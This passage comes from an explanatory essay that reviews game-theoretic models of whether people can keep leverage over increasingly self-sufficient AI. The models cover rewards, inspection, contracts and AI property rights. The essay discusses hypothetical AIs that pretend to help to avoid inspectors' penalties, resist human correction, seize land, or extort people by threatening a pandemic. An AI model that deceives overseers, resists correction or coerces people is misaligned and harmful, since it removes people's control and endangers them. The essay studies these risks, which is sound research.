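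The prospects improve a lot if people also reward helpful systems in normal times, with something such as money or hardware. In the example, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal growth is enough to make selection favour constant helpfulness, even if the AI can repair itself. But because the reward is measured against the AI's own growth, people would have to provide more and more to keep it at 12.5% as AI expanded, much as they would have to do more and more damage to keep their leverage in Mohseni's model.

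Somebody also has to check which systems deserve support. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave it to others do better. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, which would be slow, and they admit leaving out complex institutions. A tax-funded inspection agency is one possible solution.

Punishing unhelpful systems too harshly can encourage them to pretend to help. In one example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that cuts an unhelpful system's growth by between about 12% and 56% makes real helpfulness the best strategy. A harsher penalty favours pretending, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake, while systems that pretend well escape punishment.

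Whether 8% would be enough for people depends on how much good and harm AI does. If a helpful action does as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI's influence on people grows without limit as AI becomes more abundant, people need more than half of its behaviour to be helpful. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions and found that selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. Adding a 20% reward raised this to 36%. They had to guess the ranges for their assumptions, so these percentages are not forecasts either.

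The AIs in this model do not plan, unlike those in Thompson's and Mohseni's models. An AI that could plan might help people reliably until it could repair itself.

### An AI with no use for people

An AI that stopped needing people would also have less reason to force them to work. Mohseni attributes a similar reply to the writer Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. The plantation evidence supports part of this, because planters used force to get labour they needed.

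Mohseni's model allows for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what people have. In that case, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI with no use for human work might still want the land, energy and materials that people live on.

Thompson's paper also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might do harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with. An AI that wanted nothing from them would have no use for a payment, and a dominant AI that wanted their land could take it. Payment would work only if people could provide something more cheaply than the AI could make or seize it.

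Mohseni takes a second argument from Barnett, that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people who care only about consumption, because satisfying them takes few resources. Mohseni agrees but points out that people may also want to be able to correct the AI. Even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to resist correction, since people might change what it is doing. The more likely people are to use this power, the more the AI must care about them before it will let them have it. An AI with a limited goal might keep people fed and comfortable but refuse to let them overrule it, which would fail Pettit's standard of freedom.

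### Contracts and property for AI

Some writers want to give AI a stake in peace while it still needs people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for harm done to them. In their summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that the law already gives such rights to corporations and states. The proposal is meant to protect people, whether or not AIs have welfare.

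*AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between an AI and people, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks first gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. By attacking, the AI gets 4 instead of 3 if people are peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if they attack, and people face the same payoffs.

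Contracts create gains from trade that war would destroy. If trade is worth another 0.5 a year to each side and the discount factor is 0.9, all the trades together are worth 5. Peace is then worth 8, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein think a simple right not to be needlessly harmed would do little, and in this example it would add no gains from trade. Even with trade, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack, so contracts make peace possible but do not guarantee it.

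The effect fades as the AI needs people less. If trade becomes worth only 0.05 a year to the AI, the whole series of trades is worth 0.5, peace is worth 3.5, and attacking is again the better option for the AI. Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit, and Mohseni notes that their proposal does not cover the most capable AIs, which might want nothing that people could offer.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights with weaker AIs in mind. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would risk being shut down if it stole, but with property rights it could buy or make them openly. It would also have less reason to hide what it wanted.

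A commenter on the essay objects that an AI would still break the law whenever it expected to gain, for example if it could profit from secretly releasing a pandemic. Barnett had cited research suggesting that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. The commenter replies that the bargain may be extortion, in which people pay the AI not to release the disease and then face a larger demand. Barnett answers that people mostly avoid fraud and violence because societies have made them unprofitable, and that laws could make them unprofitable for most AIs too.

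Barnett's answer is reasonable for AIs that others can still catch and punish, as in the first of Thompson's cases, but it doesn't apply to an AI that nobody can punish. Other AIs might enforce the law against it, perhaps because they feared for their own property. Mohseni responds that people would then depend on whether those AIs cared about them.
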